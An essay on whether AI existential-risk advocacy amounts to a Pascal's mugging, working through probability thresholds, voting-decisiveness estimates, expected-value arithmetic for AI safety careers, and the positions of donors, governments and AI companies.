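Most of the objections in The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* were about the drawbacks of slowing down and the motives for proposing it. Donald Trump said that guard-rails would only benefit China. Some people thought the warnings were a sales pitch, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Ed Zitron, a well-known AI sceptic, complained that nobody had explained what a slowdown meant. In these objections, the equivalent of the wallet in Pascal's mugging is America's lead over China, and the probability of extinction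 is hardly mentioned.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* came closer to the old Pascal's mugging charge. It responded to two posts by Anthropic engineers, one of whom put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The article called such claims about present-day AI "laughable on their face" and parodied the reasoning by claiming a 2 per cent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment, so people had better give money to blogs to make sure they have guardrails. The parody relies on the 2 per cent figure having no basis. It would work equally well with 50 per cent, so it criticises invented evidence rather than the use of small probabilities.

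The writer compared the engineers' warnings to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who foresaw it but did not help to create it. The fear of punishment is supposed to make people build the AI. That reasoning is closer to Pascal's original Wager than to any argument for regulation, and it supports the opposite of a slowdown. The writer suspected that people in the industry wanted the public to accept AI as inevitable and to argue only about how to build it. That suspicion fits a company that warns of extinction while it trains its next model, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who want all such work to stop.

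The New Republic opened its review of Robert Wright's book *The God Test* with another old objection, Diderot's reply to Pascal that an imam could reason the same way. The same problem arises in AI policy when one person says that unregulated AI may kill everyone and another says that regulation will hand the future to a dictatorship. If both appeal only to the size of the disaster they fear, neither gives a government a reason to prefer one policy over the other. The government has to compare the evidence for each danger and how much each policy would help.

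### How popular is the charge?

Pascal's mugging may not be among the objections to AI risk advocacy that people raise most often. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the three arguments they believed were the most popular and the most frequently cited or implied in the media: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Pascal's mugging was not among them. They relied on judgement rather than a count, and did not claim that the list was complete. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but leaving out the charge did not obviously help his side, since advocates had a ready answer to it.

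According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues doubted a main premise of the argument, that such talk had increased hype and investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that the success of ChatGPT had attracted the investment, and that worries about extinction followed.

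The argument overlaps with the Pascal's mugging charge, because both concern what people give up to guard against a speculative danger. Swoboda and colleagues include among their examples a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that it took the focus away from more important things. But she did not accuse anyone of using vast stakes to make up for the low probability, and that accusation is what distinguishes the charge from ordinary disagreement about priorities.

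The autumn 2026 dispute between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker began with a different question, the nature of intelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quoted Pinker's first argument, that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a power that can grow without limit. Pinker held that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, AI will eventually surpass people. Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on intelligence, rationality and the difference between AI safety and "AI doom". Their dispute over intelligence is about whether the danger is real, so the size of the stakes cannot settle it.

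## Which probability has to be small

Since 2015, advocates have mostly answered the charge by saying that an AI catastrophe is likely. In April 2026 Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, rejected that answer. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley argued that whether something is a mugging depends on the probability that one's own efforts make the difference, so a high probability of catastrophe does not refute the charge.

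Thornley imagined that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for a wallet. The victim puts the chance that he can do it at one in a "bajillion", and the stranger points out that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the coin. When the victim objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be because the probability of hell is 50 per cent, which is true but gives the victim no reason to pay.

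Thornley nevertheless thought that the charge does not apply to people who work on AI safety, because the situation is still "really up-in-the-air" and anyone can indirectly influence the people who matter. Thornley put readers at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

This is the weakest part of the post. If each of four people in a chain has a one-in-a-hundred chance of persuading the next, the message has a one-in-100-million chance of reaching the president, who still has to do something that works. One commenter gave a better argument, that American policymakers are fairly easy to meet and both parties already distrust the big technology companies. A single conversation with a policymaker removes most of the chain. But a probability can be "way higher than 1 in a bajillion" and still be very small, and access to a politician doesn't show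 that the resulting law would prevent a catastrophe.

The best objection in the LessWrong comments on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* was that people who cite a high probability of catastrophe are usually discussing what society or the American government should do. They assume that a determined society could greatly reduce the risk, and given that assumption, their answer to the mugging charge is sound. The reply, apparently from Thornley, accepted this for governments. But he had mostly heard the answer given to individuals who worried that they were being mugged into an AI safety career, and for them the equivalent assumption about their own efforts is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

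### One in 10 million

Suppose that catastrophe has a 10 per cent probability, that it would kill all eight billion people now alive, and that one person's career removes a millionth of the risk:

0.10 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001

0.0000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800

The career has a one-in-10-million chance of making the difference and saves 800 lives in expectation, with no future generations counted.

Some proposed thresholds would treat this chance as zero. A forum user's summary of Petra Kosonen's Global Priorities Institute paper mentions two from the eighteenth century. The Comte de Buffon ignored anything less likely than one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and the Marquis de Condorcet set his threshold at one in 144,768. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis suggested that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging at probabilities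 of one in a million or above. He was more cautious below that, and thought one in 10 billion might well be Pascalian. One in 10 million falls between those two figures.

Lewis's examples suggest that people often act on smaller chances than they realise. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure very rarely brings down an airliner, so a pilot who skips one refresher course will almost certainly never cause a crash, but passengers still want pilots to take the course. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries an eight-in-a-million risk of injury. A person could ignore that risk once, but not every day for a lifetime.

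The unit of time matters for AI work too. A one-in-10-million chance over a 40-year career is about one in 100 billion per working day, so a researcher who ignored any chance below one in a billion would have reason to take up the career but no reason to work on any given day.

A more useful test is to compare the career with other uses of the money. At $100,000 a year, the career costs $4 million, which would save about 1,200 people if spent on bed nets at MacAskill's 2015 price of $3,400 a life. For a donor who counts only living people, the career is therefore a somewhat worse buy than bed nets, though in the same range, and the donor can conclude this without any rule against small probabilities. If the career removed a hundred-thousandth of the risk instead of a millionth, it would be several times better than bed nets.

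### The comparison with voting

Beckstead and Wiblin had both compared work on existential risk with voting. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Pascal's Mugging* uses the comparison to reject the charge, arguing that the case for AI safety is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, which nobody plausibly considers a mugging.

The published odds are similar. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used forecasts made a week before the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the winner would need the state by the probability that its vote would be tied in that case. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the election, the same figure as in the example above. The average American voter had a one-in-60-million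 chance.

Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, used a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, in which 68,000 extra votes in Pennsylvania raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning by two percentage points:

0.02 ÷ 68,000 ≈ 0.0000003

That is about one in three million for each vote. A vote in a typical swing state had about half that chance of mattering.

The philosopher Jason Brennan once calculated much longer odds, about one in 10^2,659, that a single vote would decide an election the size of the 2004 presidential contest. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* traces this number to the assumption that every voter independently has the same chance, say exactly 50.5 per cent, of choosing one candidate. With more than 100 million voters, that candidate's share is then almost certain to be very close to 50.5 per cent, so Brennan's assumption of a close but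 untied election had already made a tie all but impossible.

Ord worked out a minimum that needs much less. Suppose there are *n* other voters and the underdog has a probability *p* of winning. Assume only that the possible vote shares have a single most likely region, with probabilities falling away on either side. On at least one side of the 50 per cent mark, the outcomes then become more likely as they approach a tie. That side has about *n*/2 possible outcomes, with a total probability of at least *p*, so the tie must be at least as likely as their average:

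*p* ÷ (*n*/2) = 2*p*/*n*

If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance and a million other people vote, one vote has at least a one-in-five-million chance of deciding the result. The formula behind this figure applies to a simple majority vote and needs adapting for the electoral college. It also gives a very small probability in a one-sided race. Gelman (2024) told a reader in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that the chance of a tie in California is far below one in 20 million.

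Brennan's figure shows why people who make the charge should be wary of numbers such as 10^−65. A probability that small is believable only if the model behind it is practically certain to be right. If someone gives even a 1 per cent chance to a looser model, in which a vote has a one-in-100-million chance of mattering, their overall probability must be at least one in 10 billion.

The comparison with voting therefore rebuts the claim that one in 10 million is too small to consider, but it doesn't show that a researcher's chance is anywhere near that. People can estimate the chance of a tied presidential election without ever having seen one, because close elections provide data. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed how forecasting models can use such data. One of Neyman's readers disputed the Pennsylvania figure and arrived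 at one in 874,000, and Neyman agreed that by the week before the election, about one in a million was right. They disagreed by a factor of four, and had polls, past polling errors and a count of voters as evidence.

Estimates for AI researchers vary far more. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, supposes in its middle case that the field has a 50 per cent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, and divides the credit among 2,500 researchers. In its low case, 10,000 researchers share a 1 per cent chance of a one-point cut:

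Middle: 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 2,500 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Low: 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million

The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither comes from measuring what researchers have achieved. Dividing the credit equally also overstates what a newcomer adds. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 people probably have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000 people, so each extra person adds less than the average.

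*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one more career in the field averts 49 "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. That is a reduction of about one in 20,000. The model assumes that the field has 350 people and that returns diminish as it grows. With 2,500 people already in the field, the same assumptions give about seven microdooms, or one in 140,000. The post calls its models "extremely naive" and assumes that the risk from AI is above 20 per cent.

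Safety work may also do harm, as Karnofsky argued about MIRI in 2012. An extra vote for Harris could not have made her lose, but safety research can give people false confidence in a method that doesn't work. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought the whole difficulty was making sure one's effect was positive, since even worthless research does harm by taking up attention. If a career has a two-in-10-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a one-in-10-million chance of causing one, the net reduction in risk is one in 10 million, as in the example. If the two probabilities are reversed, the expected result is 800 more deaths.

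Voters have a version of this problem too. Neyman would have been surprised if the Pennsylvania estimate was off by more than a factor of five, but admitted that his estimates of what is good for the world might be off by a factor of a hundred, or have the wrong sign. A voter knows what the ballot does but may be wrong about the candidate, whereas a safety researcher can be quite sure that extinction would be bad but have little idea whether the research makes it less likely.

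In a comment below Lewis's post, a reader named Richard proposed that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks solid evidence. If astronomers could show that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would accept the calculation. Richard's test fits Karnofsky's 2010 complaint better than any probability threshold does. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to lower the estimate to allow for weak evidence, and then act on the result. His method lets a researcher with modest evidence still get a modest answer, but someone has to decide how much to lower the estimate.

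### Donors, governments and laboratories

Someone who gives $1,000 towards the $4 million career contributes one four-thousandth of its chance of success, or one in 40 billion. Under a rule that ignored any probability below Lewis's one in 10 billion, the researcher should continue, but donors giving $1,000 each should stop paying the salary.

Kosonen answered that people should consider what they can achieve together. In one example, an asteroid is approaching and there are many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If everyone dismisses their own launch as pointless, the asteroid hits, even though launching all the defences would almost certainly have stopped it. A commenter on Thornley's post made the same argument about the man in the alley, supposing that a bajillion payments together would certainly save everyone.

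Whether many payments achieve more than one depends on why each is likely to fail. A thousand asteroid defences are much better than one because they can fail for separate reasons, but if the man in the alley is lying, giving him a thousand wallets achieves no more than giving him one. AI safety research is probably a mixture of these cases. Researchers who try different approaches can fail for separate reasons, but they will fail together if they all rely on the same mistaken theory.

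A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper raised the deeper objection that a utilitarian compares only the options she has, which don't include what ten thousand other people might do. That is right, but a donor who maximises expected value doesn't need to consider the group, because a one in 40 billion chance of saving eight billion lives still saves 0.2 lives in expectation for $1,000. Only donors who ignore small probabilities need a further reason to count the group's chance as their own.

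Governments can more easily treat the decision as a collective one, since they can pay for the whole programme. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only the present generation. Counting every possible future person would commit a government to extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They concede that the AI estimate is the most speculative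 of the three.

American cost-benefit analysis values preventing one death at roughly $10 million. A one-in-10-million chance of saving 340 million Americans is equivalent to saving 34 lives, which would be worth $340 million. That is 85 times the cost of the $4 million career, which narrowly lost to bed nets. The probability is the same in both comparisons, but a donor can save a life abroad for $3,400, while a government routinely pays thousands of times more to save one at home. Officials still need evidence that the work would help, and if they restrict AI instead of funding research, they also have to count the cost of the restrictions.

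For a company that builds advanced AI, the probability of making the difference may not be small, since its own system could cause the catastrophe. Executives can reply that a competitor would build the same thing anyway, but if every company reasons this way, none stops. Shulman and Thornley also warn of a "winner's curse". Suppose five companies estimate the chance that a new kind of system will cause a catastrophe at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and each would release it if its own estimate were below 3 per cent. The most optimistic company releases it, no matter how well founded the other four estimates are. A company that is more willing than its rivals to go ahead therefore has reason to doubt its own estimate.

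One commenter on Thornley's post thought the alley scene had the wrong victim, since nobody was asking readers for their wallets. A scene closer to the original, he wrote, would have the head of Microsoft meet a stranger who wants $140 billion to create God and promises that the investor can be God's boss.
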